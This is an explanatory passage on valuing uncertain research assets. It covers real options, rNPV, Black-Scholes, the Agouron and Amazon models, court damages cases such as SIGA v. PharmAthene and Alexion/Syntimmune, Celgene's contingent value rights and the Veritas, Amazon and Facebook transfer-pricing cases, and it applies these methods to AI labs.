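Published success rates already reflect some of these decisions, because poor market prospects are a leading reason companies drop drugs, according to Chancellor. An appraiser who puts those rates into a tree and then adds the right to stop counts some withdrawals twice and undervalues the drug.

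### The Black-Scholes formula

As the steps of a tree get shorter, its value for a simple option approaches the one given by the Black-Scholes formula of 1973:

C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T]/(σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

C is the value of the option, and N(d) is the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below d. The other inputs are:

| Input | For an option on a share | For a research project |
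|---|---|---|
| S | The share price today | What the finished product would be worth today |
| K | The fixed price at which the holder may buy | The cost of finishing and launching the product |
| T | Years until the option expires | Years until the company must decide |
| r | The interest rate on safe loans | The same |
| σ | The share's volatility | The volatility of the finished product's value |

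Suppose a lab can spend $1 billion five years from now to turn a research result into a product that would be worth $500 million today, and the interest rate is 4%. Launching now would lose $500 million, but the right to launch later is worth $56 million if the volatility of the product's value is 30%, $187 million at 60%, and $302 million at 90%.

The formula assumes that value moves in many small steps, but a failed trial can wipe out a drug's value in a day. The appraiser therefore has to account for the chance of technical failure separately. WIPO adds that the formula assumes the option holder doesn't affect the asset. That is reasonable for someone trading options on a large company's shares, but a drug company or lab can change a market by entering it. The formula is generally better suited to warrants on shares, such as the one OpenAI gave its foundation, than to research.

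### Agouron's drugs and its share price

*Real-Options Valuation for a Biotechnology Company* (Kellogg and Charnes, 2000) values Agouron as the sum of its drug projects. An earlier conference version, *Valuation of a Biotechnology Firm* (Kellogg, Charnes and Demirer), sets out the calculations. In mid-1994 Agouron had two cancer drugs in Phase I, and its HIV drug, Viracept, had not yet reached human trials. The model used industry-average costs, durations and success rates for every project. Those success rates implied a 24% chance of approval for a drug entering Phase I, more than three times the rate in Chancellor's newer data.

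Their decision tree was an rNPV with five possible levels of sales for an approved drug. A "breakthrough", with a 10% chance, would have peak sales of $1.3 billion a year. An average drug, with a 60% chance, would peak at $66 million a year. A project at the earliest stage was worth about $0.8 million. Its 1.3% chance of becoming a breakthrough added $7.5 million to that value, and all the other outcomes together subtracted $6.7 million.

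The second method was a binomial lattice, a tree whose branches rejoin, with a volatility of 26%. It included the right to abandon a drug and a growth option, which is the right to develop another drug after launching the first.

| Date | Viracept's progress | Decision tree | Binomial lattice | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1994 | Before human trials | $4.31 | $4.51 | $5.63 |
| October 1994 | About to enter Phase I | $5.70 | $5.87 | $5.63 |
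| June 1995 | In human trials | $7.17 | $8.51 | $11.81 |
| June 1996 | In human trials | $10.26 | $10.44 | $19.50 |
| December 1996 | Filing for approval | $15.05 | $15.45 | $33.88 |

The decision tree and the lattice both gave values fairly close to Agouron's share price while all its drugs were at an early stage, but by the time the company filed for approval, its shares cost more than twice what either method implied. The lattice added 2% to 5% to the decision tree's value on four of the five dates, and 19% on the fifth. The right to stop developing a drug was worth little because the drug's value at launch was so much larger than the remaining research costs that the company would almost never have stopped.

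Kellogg and colleagues suggest that investors expected Viracept to do better than an average drug, partly because regulators were under political pressure to approve HIV treatments. When they assumed faster approval, higher success rates and better sales, their decision-tree valuation was 19% above the share price in June 1996 and 16% below it in December.

This is weak support for the model, because they chose the new assumptions with hindsight. By then they knew that Viracept had gone from the start of Phase II to launch in less than two years and had sold more than $400 million in its first full year. An appraiser in 1996 could have known about the political pressure, but not the sales. Agouron is also a single company whose main drug succeeded, so the comparison can't show how the model would have done on companies whose drugs failed.

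### Amazon's uncertain growth

Amazon in 1999 had no trial results to wait for. Schwartz and Moon (2000), in *Rational Pricing of Internet Companies*, therefore modelled uncertainty about its growth:

dR/R = μ dt + σ dz₁

dμ = κ(μ̄ − μ) dt + η dz₂

In the first equation, revenue R grows at a rate μ, with random shocks of size σ. In the second, the growth rate drifts towards a long-run rate μ̄ at speed κ, with shocks of size η. The dz terms are random draws. The simulation covered 100,000 possible futures, each lasting 25 years, and counted Amazon as bankrupt and worthless once its cash ran out.

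Revenue growth started at 11% a quarter and drifted towards 1.5%, with the gap halving about every ten quarters. Running costs were 94% of revenue plus $75 million a quarter. These cost assumptions were already favourable to Amazon, because with its past costs the model would have projected that it never made a profit.

The model valued the whole company at $5.5 billion, even though Amazon went bankrupt in 27.9% of the futures. Small changes to the inputs moved this figure a lot:

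| Change | Value of Amazon |
|---|---|
| None | $5.5 billion |
| Initial growth of 12.1% a quarter instead of 11% | $6.6 billion |
| Shocks to growth (η) of 3.3% a quarter instead of 3% | $6.3 billion |
| Growth slows 10% faster | $4.3 billion |
| Running costs of 95% of revenue instead of 94% | $4.3 billion |

More uncertainty about growth raises the company's value, as in Pastor and Veronesi's model of technology shares. In the Amazon model, median revenue ten years ahead was $2.2 billion a quarter and mean revenue was $3.8 billion.

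After allowing for debts and staff options, Schwartz and Moon valued an Amazon share at $12.42. The market price at the end of 1999 was $76.125. Their model could match that price if shocks to growth were twice as large, but this implied a share price volatility of 182% a year. The base case implied 106%, which was in line with how the shares had moved. The model could also match the market price if Amazon's profit margin were 30% instead of 6%.

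The bankruptcy rule makes the value too low, because a company with good prospects can raise more money when its cash runs out. *Rational Pricing of Internet Companies Revisited* (Schwartz and Moon, 2000) added future financing and uncertain costs to the model.

Knowledge at Wharton reported that Amazon's shares peaked at $113 in December 1999 and fell to just under $28 on 31 July 2000. The company had just announced that its second-quarter sales were only 1% higher than in the first quarter. By autumn 2001 the shares were below $10, and they didn't return to $76 until 2007. Amazon later became one of the world's most valuable companies, helped by renting out computing power, a business it didn't have in 1999. The fall and the later success don't establish whether the 1999 price was right. Schwartz and Moon provide better evidence by showing that the price required assumptions that were already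 hard to defend at the time.

### Applying the methods to AI labs

AI research has something like stages, since a lab can test an idea on a small model before paying for a large training run. But no regulator decides what counts as a pass, and labs seldom publish their failures, so appraisers have no equivalent of Chancellor's success rates. If a project has three steps, each with a chance of success somewhere between 30% and 60%, the overall chance could be anything from 2.7% to 21.6%. A buyer with access to a lab's internal records could narrow that range by counting how often promising small experiments had worked at full scale.

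A lab also spends continuously, and may save less by stopping than a drug company would. A drug company that gives up after Phase II avoids the cost of Phase III. A lab that cancels a training run may still have to pay for the computing power it reserved, and may lose customers to rivals with newer models. Unlike a fixed ten-year contract, one with a short notice period, such as Anthropic's with SpaceX, preserves much of the value of being able to stop.

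Patents can keep competitors from selling the same drug for years. AI labs have weaker protection, because rivals can often reproduce a technique or hire people who know it. A lab's product can therefore lose value while the lab waits to launch it. In the earlier example, the right to launch a product in five years was worth $187 million at 60% volatility. If competition reduces the product's value by 30% a year in the meantime, the right is worth about $5 million.

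Schwartz and Moon's model doesn't need stages, but for a company growing as fast as Anthropic, its results are extremely sensitive to how quickly growth slows. Without random shocks, above-normal growth eventually multiplies revenue by e^((μ₀ − μ̄)/κ), where μ₀ is the initial growth rate, μ̄ is the normal rate, and κ is the speed at which growth returns to normal. For Amazon, that multiple was a little under four. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to a yearly pace of $67 billion. If its excess growth halves every ten quarters, as Amazon's did in the model, revenue reaches about $11.5 trillion a year before adding normal growth. If it halves every five quarters, the figure is $880 billion. Anthropic's growth slowed from more than 100% the quarter before, which suggests halving every quarter and gives only $112 billion, but one slowdown is far too little evidence to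 choose between these rates.

### Objections to real options

Oil and gas companies were early users of real options, and the method spread to other industries from the mid-1990s. Adam Borison's critique is titled *Real Options Analysis: Where are the Emperor's Clothes?*

A common complaint about real options is that no traded asset moves in value with the project. Listed AI shares don't solve this. If a rival's research succeeds, Anthropic's shares might rise because investors become more hopeful about AI, or fall because a competitor has become stronger. WIPO accepts the objection. Where an appraiser can estimate the probabilities and the company's usual discount rate, it suggests using them in an ordinary decision tree. It reports that many users still find binomial trees helpful where that isn't possible, and that the results often don't depend much on the exact interest rate. An ordinary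 decision tree can still include the right to stop, but its result depends on the appraiser's own probabilities.

Critics also say that appraisers invent the volatility. Kellogg and colleagues chose their 26% so that the top branch of the lattice would reach the value of a breakthrough drug, rather than measuring it in a market. Schwartz and Moon chose the size of the shocks to growth so that the model would match the volatility of Amazon's shares. That is better evidence, but it isn't available for an unlisted lab. WIPO warns against assuming a high volatility just because a company doesn't understand a project well. Doing so would make the project appear more valuable simply because the appraiser knows less about it.

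The Black-Scholes formula also understates the chance of extreme outcomes for some AI labs. The invented lab with a 1% chance of being worth $50 trillion in eight years was worth $240 billion today. If its growth followed the bell curve that the formula assumes, with an average return of 12% a year, its chance of reaching $50 trillion would be at most about 1 in 700 at any volatility. Beyond a certain point, raising the volatility lowers that chance, because the typical outcome has to fall to keep the average the same. An appraiser who accepts the 1% estimate can give that outcome its own branch in a decision tree, as Kellogg and colleagues did with breakthrough drugs.

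The most serious criticism of real options is that they can justify any price. The right to launch a product can't be worth more than the finished product, which is $500 million in the example above, but an appraiser can raise that limit by exaggerating the finished product's value. The method can also provide evidence against a high price, as it did for Amazon. An opposing expert can check any such valuation as Schwartz and Moon did, by working out what growth, margin and volatility the price would require and comparing them with the company's record.

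## Courts that had to price unproven drugs

In December 2006, SIGA Technologies, a small company, broke a promise to PharmAthene to negotiate a licence for its experimental smallpox drug, ST-246. Delaware's courts took nine years to decide how much PharmAthene had lost. The possible awards ranged from about $200,000 to more than $1 billion, and nobody had sold a dose of the drug when the trial began in January 2011.

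### A failed merger and a promised licence

By late 2005 SIGA was running out of money. It thought ST-246 needed another $16 million, and it had never brought a drug to market. PharmAthene, which also worked on defences against biological weapons, was willing to discuss a merger. But it had already backed out of one with SIGA in 2003, so this time SIGA insisted on agreeing licence terms first.

Under the term sheet, as Seitz (2015) recounts in *SIGA Technologies, Inc. v. PharmAthene*, PharmAthene would get worldwide rights to the drug and pay $6 million in fees, up to $10 million as the drug passed certain milestones, and royalties of 8% to 12% of sales. SIGA would also get half of any profit margin above 20% on sales to the US government. The term sheet's footer read "Non Binding Terms". PharmAthene then lent SIGA $3 million. Both the loan agreement and the merger agreement obliged the companies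 to negotiate a licence in good faith, in line with the term sheet, if the merger fell through.

The drug's prospects improved quickly in 2006. It protected monkeys completely in one trial, passed a first safety trial in people, and attracted $21.9 million in government funding. After the first grant, SIGA's chief scientist wrote that "we could have gone all the way ourselves". SIGA ended the merger in October and offered PharmAthene a licence with $335 million in upfront and milestone payments instead of $16 million, and PharmAthene sued.

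SIGA's internal emails from that November show how loosely people can value such a drug. A lawyer for its largest shareholder put ST-246 at $3 billion. A colleague pointed out that his spreadsheet used a 33% profit margin, and that a 75% margin would give $5.1 billion. The lawyer replied that the higher margin made the value "unreasonably high", adjusted some other assumptions, and arrived at $5.6 billion. SIGA's entire market value was $139 million.

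### A share of the profits instead of a sum

PharmAthene's valuation expert, Jeffrey Baliban, forecast ten years of sales, subtracted costs, and split the profit according to the term sheet. He then multiplied by an 84% chance of success and discounted at 23.1% a year, which makes his model a simple risk-adjusted net present value (rNPV). He estimated PharmAthene's loss at $1.07 billion using what people knew in December 2006, and $1.017 billion using what they knew in November 2009. With information from April 2010, the estimate fell to $402 million, and one more year's delay in sales would have removed another $90 million.

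In 2011 the trial judge ruled that SIGA had negotiated in bad faith, but that any lump sum was too speculative because the drug might never make a profit. He instead ordered SIGA to pay PharmAthene half of any profits above the first $40 million, until ten years after the first sale. The court therefore didn't have to forecast sales, and PharmAthene still bore the risk of the drug failing, as it would have under a licence.

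Delaware's Supreme Court overturned the award in 2013, though it upheld the finding of bad faith. It held that a company can recover the profits it expected from a final contract if only the other side's bad faith prevented that contract, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell discusses SIGA Technologies, Inc. v. Pharmathene, Inc* (2013). The company must prove its loss with reasonable certainty. The justices sent the case back because the profit share rested partly on a legal doctrine that doesn't apply where a contract already contains the promise. They did not decide whether a court could order such a share for breach of contract alone.

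### From $1.07 billion to $113 million

The same judge now awarded a lump sum. Parsons (2014), in *PharmAthene, Inc. v. SIGA Technologies, Inc*, kept Baliban's model and changed several of its inputs:

| Input | Baliban | The court |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 84% | 84% |
| Discount rate | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| Price per course of treatment | $100, rising 3% a year | Same |
| First sales | 2008 | 2010 |
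| First order for the US stockpile | 14.8 million courses | 14.8 million courses |
| First order for the US military | 250,490 courses | 125,245 courses |
| First orders from other countries | 14.8 million courses | None |
| Repeat orders as stocks expired | Every four years | None |
| Total sales | 91.9 million courses | 14.9 million courses |

The court accepted Baliban's estimate of the stockpile order because he could show how he had arrived at it. The government kept roughly one dose of smallpox vaccine for each of 295.5 million Americans, and both companies had assumed in their negotiations that 5% of people couldn't use the vaccine. For the military, Baliban had used 10% without explaining why, so the court halved his estimate of that order. There was plenty of evidence that the US government was preparing for a smallpox attack, but little about other governments' plans. Nobody in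 2006 could responsibly estimate what repeat orders the government would place nine years later.

Two of these changes explain most of the fall. The court assumed 16% as many courses, which cuts $1.07 billion to about $174 million. Discounting for a two-year delay at 23.1% a year reduces that to about $115 million. After a few smaller corrections, the final award was $113 million. The match is partly luck, since costs and milestone payments also changed.

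The 84% and the 23.1% discount rate may both account for the risk that the drug fails. Compared with a 12% rate, 23.1% takes a further 31% off a payment due in four years, and if part of that is an allowance for failure, the model counts failure twice. SIGA's expert argued instead that the rate left out many risks. Parsons found the rate reasonable and thought it also covered much of the danger from competing drugs. He held it against SIGA's expert that he had offered no valuation of his own, which left the court with only one model to work from.

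With interest accrued since 2006, the January 2015 judgment came to $194 million, according to JD Supra. The Supreme Court affirmed it that December, when SIGA was already in bankruptcy. FDAnews' *Court Upholds $113M Award to PharmAthene from Siga* questioned whether PharmAthene would ever collect, but SIGA finished paying in November 2016.

### A certain loss of an uncertain amount

The award depended on a distinction between whether PharmAthene had lost anything and how much it had lost. A claimant must prove with reasonable certainty that it would have made some profit. The court may then estimate the amount, generally resolving doubts against the side that broke the contract. Otherwise a company could escape paying by pointing to uncertainty it had caused.

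Seitz stressed the limits of that last rule. Because SIGA had kept control of the drug, nobody knew what PharmAthene would have spent developing it, so the court accepted PharmAthene's estimate. But PharmAthene got nothing for foreign orders, because SIGA's breach hadn't caused the uncertainty about them.

This rule suits an asset that will probably earn something, but it is much harsher on claimants whose asset will probably earn nothing. Someone wrongly denied a stake in the invented lab with an 80% chance of failure would struggle to prove any lost profit, even though the stake could have been sold for a great deal on the day of the breach. They would do better to claim the stake's market value than lost profits.

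In 2011, after the trial, SIGA won a government contract for ST-246 worth more than $460 million. The rule against hindsight barred the judge from using that sum to calculate the award, but he treated the contract as evidence that PharmAthene had been reasonable in 2006 to expect sales to the government, and that $100 a course had been a reasonable price, since the government was now paying at least $180.

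Justice Valihura objected in a dissent that the chance of an event in 2006 stays the same even if the event later happens. That is true if everyone knows what the chance was. But suppose a court thinks the chance in 2006 was equally likely to have been 20% or 80%. The later success makes the higher figure four times as likely as the lower one, and the court's best estimate rises from 50% to 68%. So a court can learn something about the earlier odds from an outcome, although it can't learn much from just one.

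The dissent made a stronger argument when it compared the forecasts with what happened. The government's contract covered 1.7 million courses, about a ninth of what the court had assumed, and deliveries began in 2013 instead of 2010. Other countries had bought nothing. An award based on actual sales would probably have been much smaller. The later contract helped PharmAthene prove that it had lost something, but the rule against hindsight kept the low sales from reducing its award.

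Valihura would have limited PharmAthene to the $200,000 it had spent on negotiating, as courts in New York and California usually do. The majority considered this no remedy for losing a licence that SIGA itself had thought was worth billions.

### Adding up the odds of seven milestones

The drug in another Delaware dispute was easier to price because the contract stated what each success was worth. In 2018 the drug company Alexion bought Syntimmune for $400 million, plus up to $800 million if Syntimmune's antibody reached eight milestones. Alexion had to use commercially reasonable efforts to reach them. AstraZeneca, which had promised its shareholders $500 million in recurring savings, bought Alexion in July 2021. Alexion dropped the antibody that December.

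Alexion blamed early data about the drug's safety and commercial prospects. In September 2024, the court found that the pursuit of savings had influenced the decision and that Alexion had broken its promise. It also awarded Syntimmune's former shareholders $130 million for the first milestone, which the drug had already reached, according to Fierce Pharma's *AstraZeneca's Alexion loses $130M to Syntimmune shareholders in post-merger payment suit*.

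That left seven milestones with payments totaling $670 million. Zurn (2025), in *Shareholder Representative Services LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, multiplied each payment by its probability and discounted the result to the date of the breach. The discounted amounts added up to $180.9 million.

The two sides could draw on very different estimates of the drug's chances. In 2018, Syntimmune's largest shareholder had estimated an 80% chance that the drug would start a pivotal trial, the kind that can support approval. The sellers' expert put the chance between 58% and 100%, using a public database that he acknowledged misses many failed trials. By 2021, Alexion was pursuing the drug for two diseases. It had made estimates for both, then cut its estimate of approval to 10% for each after seeing new data. The court relied mainly on Alexion's estimates.

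A simplified calculation with Alexion's figures from before the cut shows how the method works:

| Milestone | Payment for each of two diseases | Alexion's odds for the two diseases | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal trial begins | $120 million | 50% and 43% | $112 million |
| US approval | $150 million | 34% and 30% | $96 million |
| European approval and pricing | $25 million | 34% and 30% | $16 million |

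These add up to $224 million before discounting, not counting the last milestone of $80 million for reaching $1 billion in yearly sales. The lower estimates would have given at most $119 million, so the award is too large to have come from them.

The contract paid when the first of the two diseases reached each stage, and again when the second did. If the two programmes are independent, the chance that at least one reaches a pivotal trial is 71.5%, and the chance that both do is 21.5%. These add up to 93%, the same as the sum of the programmes' individual chances, 50% and 43%. The sum would be the same if the programmes tended to succeed or fail together, so with equal payments the court's total barely depends on how closely the diseases are linked.

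A court could instead have awarded full payment for every event that was more likely than not, and nothing for the rest. With these odds, the sellers would have received $295 million before discounting. But if the chance of a first approval had been 49% instead of 54%, they would have received only $120 million. Under probability weighting, the same change lowers the expected total by $9 million. Weighting also gives some value to a 1% chance, which the more-likely-than-not approach values at zero. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Calculating Earnout Damages* (2025) advises companies to expect probability weighting when they design milestone payments.

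In the summer of 2025, the two sides were tens of millions of dollars apart on interest (Montgomery, 2025, *AstraZeneca, Stockholders Far Apart In Merger Damages Tally*). On 3 August 2026 the judge was still settling the final order, with one question about interest left (Zurn, 2026, *Shareholder Representative Services, LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc*). An appeal against the damages would ordinarily follow that order.

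### Celgene's $9 right

Contingent payments like Syntimmune's let people trade an asset without agreeing on its odds of success. Suppose a drug would be worth $1 billion to its owner if approved, and $1.5 billion to a larger company with a better sales force. The owner thinks the chance of approval is 60% and won't sell for less than $600 million upfront. The larger company thinks it is 30% and won't pay more than $450 million upfront. If the company instead offers $1.2 billion payable only on approval, the owner expects to receive $720 million on average and the company expects to gain $90 million, so both can accept.

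When Bristol-Myers Squibb bought Celgene in 2019, in a deal announced at about $74 billion, part of the price depended on drug approvals. For each share, Celgene's owners received $50, one Bristol share and a contingent value right (CVR) that they could trade on the stock exchange. Each CVR would pay $9 if US regulators approved all three of the specified drugs by their deadlines, and nothing otherwise. The deadline was 31 December 2020 for the multiple sclerosis drug ozanimod and the lymphoma treatment liso-cel, and 31 March 2021 for the myeloma treatment ide-cel.

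The CVR cost about $2.30 when trading began in November 2019. Dividing that price by the $9 payout gives a 26% chance of payment, or about 29% if buyers wanted a 10% yearly return while they waited. If the three approvals were independent and equally likely, a 26% chance of payment would mean each had a 63% chance. These were the odds of approval by the deadlines, which could be much lower than the odds of approval at all.

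Regulators approved all three drugs. Ozanimod and ide-cel met their deadlines, ozanimod in March 2020 and ide-cel with five days to spare. Liso-cel was approved on 5 February 2021, 36 days late. By then the CVRs had expired worthless, which saved Bristol about $6.4 billion.

UMB Bank, acting as trustee for the holders, sued Bristol in 2021. It alleged that Bristol had left necessary information out of its application and failed to prepare factories for inspection. Bristol denied this. The pandemic had also delayed inspectors. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed the suit because the bank hadn't been validly appointed trustee when it sued. The bank filed again. The judge also dismissed investors' claims of securities fraud. Neither dismissal settled whether Bristol could have met the deadline with more effort.

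### Who controls the trigger

The buyer usually controls the work after a deal, and a contingent payment can give the buyer a reason to do that work badly. If liso-cel were to earn $1 billion a year, a 36-day delay would cost Bristol about $100 million, far less than the $6.4 billion it saved. That difference explains why sellers worry, though it doesn't prove that Bristol delayed on purpose.

A payment that shrinks with each day of delay weakens the buyer's incentive to miss the deadline. If the $9 had fallen by five cents a day, the holders would have received $7.20. Paying $3 for each drug approved on time would have given them $6. Sellers can also demand a promise of effort, as Syntimmune's did, but a court may then have to decide years later what a reasonable company would have done.

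Milestone definitions can lead to disputes even when nobody delays the work. Johnson & Johnson bought the surgical robot maker Auris Health under a contract that tied some payments to regulatory approval by one route. That route closed, and a trial court held that Johnson & Johnson had an implied duty to try another. Delaware's Supreme Court disagreed in January 2026, according to *Tips From Del. Decision Nixing Major Earnout Damages Award* (Crofton, Croke and Lin, 2026). Quinn Emanuel's *Mergers & Acquisitions Update* (2026) puts the resulting reduction in damages at $300 million.

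An AI milestone would be harder to define than a drug approval, which is a public decision about one named product by a regulator independent of the buyer and seller. Suppose a company buys an AI research team and promises another $1 billion if the team's method produces a model that programs as well as a professional by the end of 2028. The contract has to specify which professionals, which tasks, and how much computing the model may use on each task. If the test questions are public, they may end up in the training data and raise the model's score without making it better at programming.

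The buyer would also control the computing power the team needs. If the contract counts only released models, the buyer could keep a successful one for internal use. It could also combine the team's method with twenty others. Measuring the method's contribution might then require training the model again without it, which could cost as much as the original training run.

Revenue is a less simple trigger than it looks because companies count it differently. In May 2026, Anthropic would have reached a milestone of $40 billion in run-rate revenue by its own count, but it probably would have missed it under a contract that excluded the resellers' share and the revenue from Amazon and Google.

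The two sides could hire an independent tester, keep the tasks secret, and guarantee the team a minimum amount of computing power, but they would still have to choose in 2026 what to measure in 2028. If the test becomes too easy or the field moves to a different kind of system, the sellers may be left, as Auris's shareholders were, with a contract that specifies a route no longer in use.

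## Software transferred abroad: Veritas, Amazon and Facebook against the US tax authority

Unlike the buyers and sellers of those drug rights, a US company and the foreign subsidiary it sells technology to usually both want a low price, because the group then pays less tax. The IRS has to argue for a higher one. Section 482 of the US tax code lets it correct prices between related companies, and the usual test is the arm's-length price, the price unrelated companies would have agreed on.

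### How cost sharing works

In a cost sharing arrangement, the parent and the subsidiary divide the world into territories. The parent might keep the United States and Canada, while the subsidiary gets the right to earn money from the technology everywhere else. Each then pays a share of future research costs equal to its share of the expected benefits. A subsidiary that expects 45% of the profit from later versions pays 45% of the cost of developing them and owns them in its territory.

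The parent also contributes a working product, and the subsidiary has to make a buy-in payment for its rights to it. Suppose the foreign rights are worth $10 billion and the subsidiary pays $4 billion. The other $6 billion of profit then arises abroad. If the tax rate is 35% at home and 12.5% abroad, the group saves $1.35 billion, at least until it brings the money home.

Three software companies fought the IRS over such payments in the US Tax Court:

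| | Veritas | Amazon | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the transfer | 1999 | 2005 | 2010 |
| Company's price | $118 million | $255 million | $6.3 billion |
| IRS's price | $1.675 billion | $3.468 billion | $19.945 billion |
| Court's price | None stated | About $779 million | About $7.8 billion |
| Court's discount rate | 20.47% | About 18% | 17.7% |

### Veritas: four years or forever

Veritas made storage management software. In November 1999 it gave an Irish subsidiary the rights to its existing programs in Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Asia. The subsidiary paid $166 million, according to the U.S. Tax Court's *Veritas Software Corp. v. Comm'r of Internal Revenue* (2009), and the companies later reduced the payment to $118 million.

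The IRS changed experts before the trial. The new expert compared the transfer to Veritas's purchases of whole companies in the 1990s, and valued everything the subsidiary received as a single package that would earn royalties forever. Business Valuation Resources' *Veritas case challenges IRS position on transfer pricing valuations* (2010) gives the expert's growth rate as 17.9% and the discount rate as 13.7%. The expert can't have assumed 17.9% growth forever, because Durand's formula gives an infinite price when permanent growth exceeds the discount rate.

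Judge Foley rejected this valuation. The programs had an average useful life of four years, and CFO reports that the judge also found the IRS's discount rate wrong and its assumed long-run growth unrealistic. According to the accountants Cooley and Pulliam, he called the expert's testimony "unsupported, unreliable and thoroughly unconvincing".

Foley preferred Veritas's own method, with corrections. Veritas had licensed software to computer makers, who offered it to their customers, and Foley took the average royalty from comparable licences as a starting point. Miller & Chevalier's *US Transfer Pricing Developments* explains that Foley then reduced the royalty over four years, because Veritas's other customers had paid less and less for software that it no longer updated.

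Suppose a royalty brings in $100 million in its first year, then $75 million, $50 million and $25 million, and then stops. It is worth $175 million at the court's discount rate and $195 million at the IRS's. A royalty that brings in $100 million every year forever is worth $730 million at the IRS's rate, even without growth. The discount rate matters little for an asset that lasts four years, so the dispute was mostly about how long the asset would last.

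### Amazon: a buy-in for technology from 2012

Amazon moved its European business to a Luxembourg subsidiary in 2005. It assumed the existing technology would lose its value over seven years and used a discount rate of 13%. According to Caplin & Drysdale's *Amazon.com v. Commissioner*, the resulting payments had a present value of $217 million. The IRS instead used a discounted cash flow (DCF) analysis to value the entire European business.

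About 58% of the IRS's price, or roughly $2 billion, came from cash the business would earn from 2012 onwards. The Tax Adviser's *Amazon wins transfer pricing case* recounts that the technology Amazon transferred in 2005 would have had little value left by 2011. The court concluded that the IRS was charging for technology Amazon hadn't yet developed in 2005, which the subsidiary was already paying for through its share of research costs.

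The court also excluded the value of Amazon's staff and of its "growth options", the chances to expand into new businesses. Byrnes explains in *Byrnes Analysis of the 200 Page Amazon Decision* that neither counted as existing intangible property under the rules then in force. The final price of $779 million was still three times what Amazon had calculated.

The government appealed, arguing in its brief, published by Tax Notes, that an independent seller would have demanded payment for everything it made available, including the staff and goodwill. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Amazon in 2019. It held that the old rules covered only assets whose value was independent of any individual's services, according to a summary by the legal research service Midpage. The judges added that the IRS would have been right under the broader rules it adopted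 in 2009.

### Facebook in 2010

Facebook's transfer to its Irish subsidiary took effect on 15 September 2010, so it became the first court test of those broader rules. The U.S. Tax Court's *Facebook, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner* (2025) describes a company with more than 500 million monthly users, about 384 million of them outside the United States and Canada. Its 2010 revenue was about $1.9 billion. It showed no advertisements on phones, and most of its 574 engineers didn't know the programming languages used for phone apps. It had displaced the social network MySpace only a year or two earlier and worried that a newer site would displace it too.

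Facebook valued the foreign rights at $6.3 billion, including $4.1 billion for its relationships with users, advertisers and app developers. The IRS valued them at $13.9 billion in 2016, raised that to $21.2 billion a month before the trial, and argued for $19.9 billion afterwards. The subsidiary was paying in yearly instalments, so the IRS's 2016 figure added only about $85 million to Facebook's income for 2010, but the total also determines the payments for later years.

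The judge, Cary Pugh, used what the 2009 rules call the income method:

Buy-in = A − B

A is the present value of the profit the subsidiary expects in its territory after paying its share of future development costs. B is the present value of what it would earn if it only licensed the finished technology and did the selling. The subsidiary keeps an ordinary return on its work and its investment, and pays the parent the rest.

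Facebook and the IRS disagreed on three main inputs:

| Input | Facebook at trial | IRS | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide revenue in 2013 | $8.1 billion | $10.0 billion | $8.1 billion |
| Discount rate | 19.36% | 14.44% | 17.7% |
| Subsidiary's return for selling advertisements | 21.3% of revenue | Costs plus 8% | Costs plus 13.9% |

All three calculations assumed long-run growth of 3% a year.

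### A forecast with a $1.9 billion gap

The revenue figures came from a three-year plan that Facebook showed its board in August 2010. The finance staff had forecast that advertising and Facebook's virtual currency would together bring in about $8.1 billion in 2013. Mark Zuckerberg wanted a more ambitious target and told them to make it $10 billion, so they added $1.9 billion of "other" revenue. Facebook had no product that would produce it, and the plan listed thinking of ideas for it as a next step.

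The IRS argued that the $10 billion forecast was Facebook's real business plan. Facebook had given it to Goldman Sachs, which was considering an investment, and to the accountants who valued its shares for tax purposes. In 2013, Facebook told the IRS that the forecast was "the most likely scenario to occur". Pugh considered that statement the IRS's strongest point, but gave more weight to the trial testimony of the people who had prepared the forecast, who explained how it came to include the $1.9 billion.

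Goldman Sachs had also cut the forecast before deciding whether to invest:

| Worldwide revenue, in billions | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's main forecast | $3.5 | $6.0 | $10.0 |
| Without "other" revenue | $3.5 | $5.9 | $8.1 |
| Goldman Sachs | $3.1 | $4.3 | $6.8 |
| Actual | $3.7 | $5.1 | $7.9 |

Pugh used the actual revenue only to check whether the forecast had been reasonable. The IRS's expert, Scott Newlon, had used Facebook's later spending on acquisitions to estimate a $9.8 billion deduction. The deduction lowered the price, but Pugh removed it, partly because a valuation as of 2010 can't use later events as an input. Facebook pointed out that without the deduction, Newlon's model valued the foreign business at $32.5 billion, more than the $30.4 billion he gave for the whole company.

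The rules call for a probability-weighted average, which is a mean. Facebook's finance staff had aimed for a number they were equally likely to exceed or miss, which is a median. The court treated the two as the same, but the difference would matter more for an AI lab. Suppose Facebook's 2013 revenue had a 25% chance of being $5 billion, a 50% chance of $8.1 billion and a 25% chance of $15 billion, the figure in its most optimistic scenario. The median would be $8.1 billion and the mean $9.1 billion. For the invented lab with an 80% chance of failure, a median forecast would give a price of zero.

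### A discount rate from a range

Both sides calculated the discount rate in the standard way:

r = risk-free rate + β × market premium

β, or beta, measures how strongly a company's value moves with the stock market. A beta of 2 means the company's value tends to rise or fall by 2% when the market rises or falls by 1%. The two sides agreed on a risk-free rate of 3.55% and a market premium of 6.7%.

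Newlon took a beta of 1.178 from listed internet companies, which gives a discount rate of 11.44%. He added two percentage points because Facebook was unlisted and one because it had only just begun to earn money abroad. Pugh accepted both reasons but found that he had no evidence for the size of either addition.

Facebook's beta of 2.36 came from a study of venture-backed companies. The study's data ended in 2005 and covered companies in many industries, including the stuffed-toy retailer Build-A-Bear Workshop. Experts on the same side also disagreed with one another. One of the IRS's witnesses used a discount rate of 19%, and one of Facebook's started from 16.28%.

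Pugh described the court as "fishing through the record" for a better number. Averaging the two sides' betas gave a rate of about 16.95%. Another of Facebook's experts had calculated 18.49%, which Pugh thought too high. The midpoint of the two rates is 17.72%, almost exactly the 17.7% Facebook had used in its original valuation, so the court adopted 17.7%.

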